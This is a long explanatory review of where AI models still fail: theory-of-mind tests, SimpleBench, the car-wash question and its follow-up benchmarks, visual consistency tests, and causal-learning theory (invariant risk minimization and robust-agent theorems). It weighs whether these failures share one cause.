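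Psychologists disagree about what such scores mean. Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it in people or machines. Ullman rejects both options, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for a language model, because we have other reasons to think that children reason about minds and they have seen far less text. The OECD makes a similar point about employers who test job applicants.

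Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend testing models as researchers test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one by one and building a case from several kinds of evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that by 2025 the stronger commercial models scored at or sometimes above the human average on standard theory-of-mind tests, though this leaves open whether the ability generalises. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes the early successes mostly to the tests being in the training data. The survey by Song and colleagues noted that small changes to the test stories could still cause errors in early 2026.

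### What the optimists and the critics expected

The best-known optimistic account of GPT-4 is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had access to an early version. They called the model an early but incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities at about the human level. They mostly wrote their own questions, in case published ones were in its training data. One asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top, which spreads the weight. They also set a version of the false-belief task in a shared computer folder, and credited GPT-4 with a very advanced theory of mind.

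Writing new questions is a good way to deal with leaked test questions. But a collection of impressive examples doesn't show how often a model fails, and Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their method was informal and partly subjective. GPT-4 scored 20% on questions about transparent containers, a weakness that a few successful examples could hide.

The account of GPT-4's weaknesses in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" has held up better than the paper's praise for its theory of mind. The paper argued that GPT-4 planned badly because it wrote its answer one word at a time without working ahead, and that further progress might require more than predicting the next word. Reasoning models still write one word at a time, but their training goes beyond predicting the next word, and they do far better on several of the tasks that GPT-4 failed.

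Hofstadter correctly predicted that programs would solve the schemas without settling whether they understood language. He was wrong to expect that they would rely on tricks made for this one test, since GPT-3, a general language model, came close to the human score. Kosinski had suggested that the ability to pass theory-of-mind tests could emerge as a by-product of learning language. The rise in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports this, whether or not the models have the ability the tests are meant to measure.

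Ullman thought combining language models with explicit models of human psychology was more promising, but expected that newer models might pass the altered stories. GPT-4 passed some of them within months. Ullman also warned that publishing the alterations would put them into future training data, so a later model's success on those eight stories would prove little.

Kocijan and colleagues predicted that AI would fail more conspicuously on questions about a pot knocked off a counter than on questions about whether a machine could be conscious. Later tests, such as SimpleBench and the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash, use similar everyday situations.

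## Unstated requirements and easy questions, 2024 to 2026

By 2023 GPT-4 had come close to human scores on the older common-sense tests, so test makers looked for everyday questions that people still answered much better than models did. SimpleBench, released in 2024, has 213 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. A question in this style might state how many ice cubes a cook drops into a hot frying pan each minute, then ask how many whole cubes are in the pan ten minutes later. It looks like an addition problem, but the realistic answer is none because the ice melts.

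### SimpleBench catches up with its human baseline

Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025, 14 points ahead of the next model. Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards, recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The introduction on SimpleBench's own page gives the same figure as the highest model score. *SimpleBench* (2026), by the browser company Tabbit, reports scores above the human average from a September 8 copy of the leaderboard.

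| Who answered | Score reported | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 17.8% | SimpleBench |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 25.1% | SimpleBench |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% | SimpleBench |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% | Doroshenko |
| Nine people | 2024 | 83.7% | SimpleBench |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% | Tabbit |
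| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% | Tabbit |

Each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for 225 answers in all. Even if the answers were independent, the human average would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and differences between people add to that. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points could easily be chance. The best models have caught up with these nine people, but a larger group might score higher or lower. *Simple Bench*, an early page by the test's author, Philip, had put the human score at 90% or more.

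Each question has six options, so guessing gets about 17% right. GPT-4o scored barely higher, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which means the wrong options misled it. OpenAI's o3-mini answered about 92% of CLadder's formal causal questions correctly but only 22.8% of these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4% with its reasoning mode on and 44.9% with it off.

The standard prompt partly explains that small difference, because it already asks ordinary models to think step by step. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the prompt also tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer". That hint is useful on a test full of misleading details, but few people would include it when asking a chatbot for advice.

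### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, and the question spread quickly. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models on it. On the first try 42 of them recommended walking, and only five answered correctly across repeated tries.

The unstated requirement is that the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply in which a chatbot called the question trickier than it sounds but still recommended walking, and gave difficulty with walking as the only reason to drive. Practical advice often depends on requirements like this. For example, the nearest pharmacy is no use if it cannot fill the prescription.

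Researchers soon collected more such questions. One collection, BrainBench, has 100 brainteasers, each scored separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that this kind of scoring can mislead, because a model may answer "drive" without considering the requirement, simply because it tends to recommend driving over walking. One can test for this by asking the same model about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car is no longer needed, so a model that answered "drive" because of the requirement should now answer "walk".

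### How distance outweighs the requirement

Li and colleagues first studied seven open models, which let researchers read the exact probability of each answer. They measured a model's preference with the log-odds

$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model gives walking a higher probability than driving, and a negative score means the reverse. At +2.2 walking is nine times as probable as driving, and at −2.4 driving is eleven times as probable as walking.

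With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and the highest corresponds to odds of about a million to one in favour of walking. Larger models were not consistently better. The seventh model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, with an average score of −2.4.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and, for comparison, asked the same models about going to a coffee shop. The coffee-shop score should fall with distance, since walking makes sense only if the shop is near. Driving to the car wash is right however near it is, so if the requirement determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance $d$ and its graph would be roughly flat.

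The car-wash graph instead had much the same shape as the coffee-shop graph, only lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

The shift $\delta$ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. Suppose a model scores +8 for a coffee shop 100 metres away and +3 for one 2 kilometres away, and its shift is −5. Its car-wash scores are then +3 and −2, so it recommends walking to the near car wash and driving to the far one. The requirement influences the answer, but a short distance outweighs it. All six failing models switched to driving at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

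GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer in much the same way. Its score also fell with distance, but even for a coffee shop 10 metres away it was only +0.9, slightly in favour of walking. A shift of about −2.5 lowers that to −1.6, which is enough for "drive". Taken alone, its answer to the viral question would suggest that it had inferred that the car has to be there.

Li and colleagues support their account with high correlations between the two graphs, at least 0.80 for every model and for two similar scenarios about petrol and tyres. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two graphs that fall steadily with distance will correlate, however steep each one is. The drop in the car-wash score, which crossed zero in six models, is stronger evidence. The method also made the models answer without reasoning first, so it measures only their immediate answers.

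### Selectivity

Commercial models' probabilities are rarely available, so Li and colleagues tested these models by writing pairs of questions and counting the answers. Their test, CORE-100, has 100 minimal pairs. An unstated requirement applies in one version of each question, and a small edit removes it in the other. For instance, a couch is too heavy to carry, so changing "couch" to "lamp" can make a trip on foot possible. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

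Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in both versions. The researchers finalised the questions before testing any models on them, so they could not favour questions that models got wrong.

Call the action that satisfies the requirement, such as driving, the cautious choice. Selectivity is the difference between how often a model makes this choice when the requirement holds and how often it does so when it does not:

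$$S=P(\text{cautious}\mid\text{requirement holds})-P(\text{cautious}\mid\text{requirement removed})$$

A model that always answers correctly has a selectivity of 1. One that always chooses to drive has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every car-wash-type question right. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice in nearly every case where the requirement held and in 18% of cases where it did not, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

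| Who answered | Cautious when the requirement holds | Cautious when it is removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first among the ten models tested in the first column, but fourth in selectivity. All ten made the cautious choice unnecessarily more often than they missed a requirement, so their scores are too high on a test that contains only questions with a requirement.

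The 95% intervals of the best four models all include the human figure, so only the other six are clearly less selective than people. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the judgements behind it to decide which questions to keep.

Selectivity weights both kinds of mistake equally, which may not suit every user. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking there to wash the car means going home again to fetch it. A user who cares only about the second mistake would do better with Claude Opus 4.6 than with DeepSeek R1, even though R1 is slightly more selective.

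#### Things that have to be there

The models did much worse when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. The ten models got these questions right 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement, such as a shop that does not offer a service or a tool that cannot do the job. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of the questions about objects right. On a question about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models gave the right answer, to drive, 46% of the time on average.

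Fourteen models showed a similar pattern on an earlier, larger set of questions from the same study. They got 61.5% right when an object had to be present and between 82% and 93% for other requirements. The researchers also weakened the misleading detail in two steps on 19 scenarios, and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then to 84.3%, as one would expect if the detail and the requirement compete.

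Some developers may have trained on the viral question, as with Ullman's published stories, since it was public for months before Li and colleagues tested these models in July 2026. Asking a pair of questions partly guards against this, because a model that has memorised "drive" will give the same answer when somebody only wants a gift card.

#### Prompts that add caution

Asking GPT-5.4 to list everything its plan required raised the share of questions it answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8% on the larger set. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04, because the model made the cautious choice more often when it was unnecessary and hardly ever caught an additional requirement.

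Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably helped, and it raised selectivity by 0.04. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. This reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model started to answer as if a requirement nearly always applied.

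The same mistake can affect grading. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100 and told it which requirement each pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions without the requirement. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it graded every answer correctly.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or unused

Models that recommend walking to the car wash have presumably learned that a car wash cleans cars. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues released SaliTrap, a test meant to find out whether such knowledge is missing or merely unused. It has 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes if it points out the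 problem and gives no plan or figure.

The results distinguish models that noticed the problem from those that did not.

| Model | Noticed the problem and declined | Noticed it but went ahead | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

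GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem in 71% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 in 68%, but Claude passed twice as often because the two models differed in what they did after noticing. Wu and colleagues took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but gone ahead, and asked about the relevant fact again without the surrounding task. The models could often supply it. They conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge, but that the numbers and the framing of the task had suppressed it.

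This is convincing for the cases they re-examined, but those are the easiest to explain that way, because a model that mentions the problem in its answer obviously has the knowledge. The cases where the model never raised the problem are more interesting, and for some models they made up more than half of the requests. Part of the evidence on these cases comes from Li and colleagues. The open models they tested did respond to the requirement in the car-wash question, since it lowered every model's preference for walking, even when the final answer was wrong.

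Some answers in the middle column may also be sensible. For example, SaliTrap counts it as a failure if a model explains that a slotted spoon will not hold water and then works out the number of trips anyway, in case the user meant an ordinary spoon.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. On CORE-100, the model only has to pick the better of two given actions. To pass SaliTrap, it has to challenge the user even though nothing in the request suggests that refusing is an option. Models may therefore apply relevant knowledge much more readily when the right answer is one of the options given.

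Wu and colleagues report that a suitable prompt greatly improves the results without retraining. SaliTrap alone cannot show whether the models really improved, because all its requests are impossible, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would also raise the model's score. Li and colleagues found much the same problem with their own prompts.

### Humanity's First Exam

Even a model that usually notices such things may not do so every time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of consistency that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. The test has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four close variants. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

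The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter because a model passes a family of four question variants only if it answers each one correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most families, at 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

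#### Errors that come in clusters

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only $0.97^{16}\approx 0.61$ of the families, by the same calculation as for Kosinski's 16-question tasks. The best five models passed about 86%, so their errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. A simple calculation gives an idea of how few. Suppose a model never makes a mistake in most families, but in a share $q$ of them it gets each answer right with probability $a$. To match the two scores, it needs

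$$1-q(1-a)=0.97\quad\text{and}\quad 1-q\big(1-a^{16}\big)=0.858$$

The solution is $q\approx0.15$ and $a\approx0.79$. Such a model would answer every question correctly in six families out of seven and get about one in five wrong in the seventh. Real families surely vary more, but the calculation shows how a model can be right 97% of the time and still have recognisable weak spots.

Whether a model's errors cluster matters to anyone who plans to let it work unsupervised. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates add up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail most tasks of 23 steps. If errors cluster, the model can complete far longer tasks made up of steps it handles well, but may fail much sooner on a task that repeatedly requires a step it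 handles badly. Testing the steps a task requires is then more useful than knowing the model's average accuracy.

The strongest and weakest models differ mainly in how consistently they solve these tasks. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five models solved every task family. The weakest solved nearly 99% of them, but only 18.6% when every answer had to be right.

#### How the questions were chosen

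Humanity's First Exam kept a question for its first draft only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a fairly weak filter, because a question that each model answered correctly 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of being kept ($1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$). Some of the questions may never have been difficult for models, which makes the later scores of 96% to 98% a little less impressive.

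SaliTrap used a much stronger filter. Its makers had a capable reasoning model attempt each request, rewrote many of those it handled correctly to hide the problem better, and kept the ones that produced failures. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common such failures are in everyday use. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate of 54.8% therefore does not mean that it mishandles almost half of the flawed requests people send. CORE-100 has no such filter, which is one reason its scores are much higher.

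Humanity's First Exam favored people in its selection, because it included only questions that at least three of four people answered correctly. Even so, people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models. Kelly and colleagues call the tasks elementary, and they are, but people still make mistakes on them, such as miscounting mugs. A person who had to give 16 correct answers in a row would sometimes slip too. Without a human score on this strict measure, nobody can say whether 85.8% is better or worse than people would do.

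#### Mistakes in seeing

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions. If all the perception errors came from those questions, they produced at least about twice as many wrong answers per question as the questions without pictures.

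More time to reason helped much less with these errors than with mistakes in text. This would be expected if the model misreads the picture at the start, because a model that sees four mugs when there are five will get the wrong total however carefully it reasons. The remaining weakness on these easy questions is therefore mostly different from the one in the car-wash question, where a single line of text gives the model all the facts it needs.

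## Whether the four weaknesses share one cause

By 2023, many researchers suspected that all four weaknesses came from one fault: models learn correlations, not the causes behind them. If so, mistakes as different as miscounting the mugs in a picture and recommending a walk to the car wash would have the same source, and one remedy might fix all four weaknesses.

### The argument from correlations and causes

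The usual example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. People look at the animal's shape when they label a picture, so a model that had learned how pictures get their labels would ignore the grass. Training a model only to lower its average error does not teach it to ignore the grass if the grass helps predict the label.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, gave a general version of this argument. They treat any set of data as the product of separate mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes:

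$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \text{Pa}_i)$$

When circumstances change, usually only a few causal mechanisms change. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs between the countries. But higher altitude lowers the temperature in much the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over. If a model instead learns P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), neither part carries over. A model that follows the causal split therefore has less to relearn in a new country.

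This explanation accounts directly for failures under distribution shift and for poor causal reasoning. Schölkopf and colleagues only hypothesise that a model which follows the causal process should be harder to fool with adversarial examples, and they cite a defence that models how a label gives rise to an image. They say little about common sense, except that infants reuse their grasp of physics to learn new tasks quickly. The claim that all four weaknesses share one cause therefore goes further than their paper. It has some appeal, though, because much of common sense is knowledge of what actions do, for example that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home.

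### Invariant risk minimization

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues had already proposed a training method based on this idea. Developers normally mix all their training data together, but this method separates the data by source, and calls each source an environment. For example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs might stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows varies between environments but the link between shape and cows does not, so the model should rely only on shape.

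The method splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the aim is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The model should minimize the total loss using only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

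Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three numbers. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, as a chest tube is an effect of a collapsed lung:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_2,\qquad X_2=Y+N_3$$

The $N$s are independent random noise. $N_3$ always has a variance of 1, while $N_1$ and $N_2$ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best linear rule for predicting $Y$ from each choice of inputs, with its mean squared error in each environment.

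| Inputs | Best rule, variance 10 | Best rule, variance 20 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1.00X_1$ | $1.00X_1$ | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | $0.95X_2$ | $0.98X_2$ | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | $0.09X_1+0.91X_2$ | $0.05X_1+0.95X_2$ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on the cause, $X_1$, is the same in both environments, so the method selects it, although it is by far the least accurate in both. This rule helps when something interferes with $X_2$. If somebody sets $X_2$ to a million, the other rules are wrong by nearly a million, while the rule based on $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

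The exact problem is hard to solve, because each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The penalty is large if scaling the model's output slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the penalty's weight.

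Arjovsky and colleagues tested this by having networks sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that used only the shapes could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinary network got 87.4% right in training but 17.1% in the test, because it had learned to rely on colour. The new method got 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% that a network scored on the test with grey digits.

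### The comparison with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), published a year later by two of the same researchers, compared ordinary training with eight methods meant to help on data from new sources, including invariant risk minimization. They used seven collections of images, each from several sources, and repeatedly trained on all but one source and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same kind of network and the same number of attempts to find good settings, training 45,900 networks in all. None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

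The result for coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose settings such as $\lambda$.

| Data used to choose the settings | Digits, ordinary training | Digits, invariant method | All seven, ordinary training | All seven, invariant method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training source in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
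| Images from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The digit scores are averages over three choices of test source, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores. The invariant method clearly won on the digits only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test source. A developer selling a model to a hospital usually hasn't seen that hospital's scans. Without test images, the method probably failed to win clearly because networks that use colour score higher on the training sources, so a developer who picks the highest score will discard the networks that ignore colour.

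The comparison is weaker evidence against the causal account than against the method. In six of the seven collections, the sources differ mainly in the kind of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and people would label a dog the same way in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested that ordinary training should do well when people label what they see, because the link from picture to label is then stable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result does not refute earlier work, and suggest scans from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

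### A theorem about robust agents

Robustness might require causal knowledge even if nobody has a good method for learning causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it does under certain conditions, regardless of how the system was trained.

In their setting an agent makes a decision and receives a utility $U$, a score that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's regret is the average utility it loses by following its own policy $\pi$ instead of the best one, $\pi^*$:

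$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

A shift is an intervention that changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift, someone who knows the utility function and sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal graph, with its probabilities, for all the variables that affect the utility. The errors in the probabilities shrink to zero as $\delta$ does, but weak causal links may be missing from the graph when $\delta$ is above zero.

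The proof assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about it. It also assumes that the decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect the utility, which is true of labelling an image but not of steering a car. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, excluding rare cases where effects cancel exactly.

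#### Reconstructing the model from bets

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program bets on whether a smoke alarm is ringing and gets one point if it is right. It cannot see or hear the kitchen. The alarm rings 80% of the time when toast is burning and 5% of the time when it isn't, but an observer who watches the bets doesn't know either figure.

The observer announces a mixed intervention that burns the toast with probability $q$ and otherwise switches the alarm off. The alarm then rings with probability $0.8q$. The best bet changes from "silent" to "ringing" when that probability passes one half, at $q=0.625$. The observer sees the bet change at $q=0.625$ and works out that burning toast sets off the alarm with probability $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

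Next, the observer prevents the toast from burning with probability $q$, and otherwise makes the alarm ring. The best bet now changes at about $q=0.526$, which shows that the alarm has a 5% chance of ringing when the toast doesn't burn. Since the chance is 80% when the toast burns, the toast must affect the alarm. The alarm can't also affect the toast, because the graph has no loops. The last part of the causal model is how often the toast burns. To find it, the observer runs a similar test that leaves the toast alone, which shows how often the alarm normally rings. If it rings 12.5% of the time, the toast must burn 10% of the time, because 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%.

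An imperfect program switches its bet slightly too early or too late. If its regret never exceeds 0.02 points, it must switch while the chance of ringing is between 49% and 51%. The observer's estimate of the 80% will then be between about 78% and 82%. Richens and Everitt extend this procedure to any number of variables.

#### What the theorem does not imply

No existing system is known to keep its regret low under every shift of this kind, so the theorem does not show that today's systems have learned causal models. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge, but they did not prove how much it requires. The theorem also does not imply that more training will produce the missing knowledge. If the training data fit two causal directions equally well, no method can learn from those data alone which one is right.

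"Learned a causal model" also means only that the model can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store a causal graph or reason with one.

According to the theorem, an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under some shift. Most importantly for the four weaknesses, an agent that does badly may still have such a model. Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions, but a system that has one may not use it that way.

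The theorem does not cover Go, because each move changes the board. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses decisions that change the environment in this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists it as a reference.

### New goals and new environments

A follow-up concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. They assumed that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They proved that one can then recover from its choices the probability $P$ that an action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

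$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 50% and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 2 points if it can handle 1,001. The method again relies on the agent's choice between two incompatible goals, since the agent probably pursues the one it can achieve more easily.

In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step need not have such a model. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, a limit that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to predict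 how an agent's surroundings will respond.

Richens and colleagues also found that adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if a smoke alarm always sounds and flashes at the same moment, an agent can plan well without knowing whether the sound triggers the flash or the reverse. It needs to know once somebody disconnects one of them. A highly capable agent can therefore still fail when its environment changes.

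### Evidence that the weaknesses come apart

If one fault caused all four weaknesses, a remedy for one might also help with the others. Adversarial training makes image classifiers rely less on fragile features, which are correlations that people do not notice. Taori and colleagues tested whether this and other protections against artificial changes to images also helped with natural changes. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks, while the natural ones came from unmodified photographs and video frames. Robustness to the artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness to the natural ones.

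Adversarial training did raise effective robustness to small changes between video frames, but at a cost in accuracy. Taori and colleagues measured that cost as relative robustness, the difference in accuracy on the shifted images between a model $f'$ with the protection and the same model $f$ without it:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

Effective robustness averaged −8.5 percentage points on one set of videos and −0.7 on the other for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. By contrast, one network trained with 300 million additional images had high accuracy, and its effective robustness was 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two sets.

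This is stronger evidence against a single remedy than against a single cause. Adversarial training removes one kind of correlation but leaves others, such as the one between cows and grassy backgrounds.

Progress since 2023 has also been uneven. The best score on SimpleBench's everyday questions more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, while the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by only about four percentage points since 2023, and that gain required adversarial training. Companies have spent far more on chatbots than on robust classifiers, which may explain part of the difference. But chatbots were still easy to fool with altered pictures in early 2026, even after large gains in reasoning.

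Schölkopf and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2021. They accepted that bigger models trained on more data would often do well on tests of distribution shift in the short term. But they objected that nobody can check in advance whether the training data are varied enough, so the error under an unseen shift could still be arbitrarily large. Higher test scores don't resolve that objection, because the tests cover only the shifts that somebody thought to include.

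Reasoning training also helped some abilities much more than others. OpenAI's o3-mini did very well on CLadder's formal causal questions but only slightly better than guessing on SimpleBench. This contrast is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because many of CLadder's answers can be guessed from surface patterns.

### Several causes instead of one

The rival view is that the weaknesses have several causes, which happen to produce similar-looking mistakes. Some errors, such as the miscounted mugs, come from perception. Others, as in the car-wash question, occur because the model does not use knowledge it has.

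Too little data is a third cause, and KataGo is the clearest case. Its search applies the rules of Go, so it models the effect of each move exactly. It still misjudged circular groups, probably because they were so rare in its training games. Arjovsky and colleagues also list too few examples and too small a network among the reasons ordinary training can fail. These causes can interact with correlations. With little data, a network tends to learn the simplest pattern that fits, such as a green background rather than the shape of a cow.

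Blaming all these mistakes on misleading correlations does not help predict which models will fail or what would fix them, because almost any mistake by a trained model fits that description. The examples here do fit it, since short distances usually go with walking and groups that look like KataGo's rings are usually safe.

The correlation account has much stronger support where researchers have varied the correlation. When Zech and colleagues made the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia in the training data, their X-ray models did worse at a third hospital. No comparable experiment links all four weaknesses. For now, the evidence supports the view that relying on correlations is a major cause of failure under distribution shift, and that the four weaknesses together have several causes.

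Researchers could test these views by training a model to rely on causes in one area and then testing it in the others without further training. If the weaknesses share one cause, the model's resistance to altered images and its common sense should improve too. If there are several causes, better vision should mainly reduce perception errors, and more examples should mainly help with rare cases. Researchers could also compare many models of similar overall ability and check whether those unusually good in one of the four areas are also unusually good in the rest. Taori and colleagues made a similar comparison for artificial and natural changes to images.

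It would also help to distinguish knowledge a system lacks from knowledge it has but doesn't use. Reconstructing a causal model from an agent's decisions can't do this alone because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may know more than its decisions reveal, for example if it plans badly. Researchers can also look for the knowledge in the network's internal activity, or ask a language model about the relevant fact directly. If either method finds knowledge that the decisions don't reflect, teaching the model more about causes is unlikely to fix the mistake.
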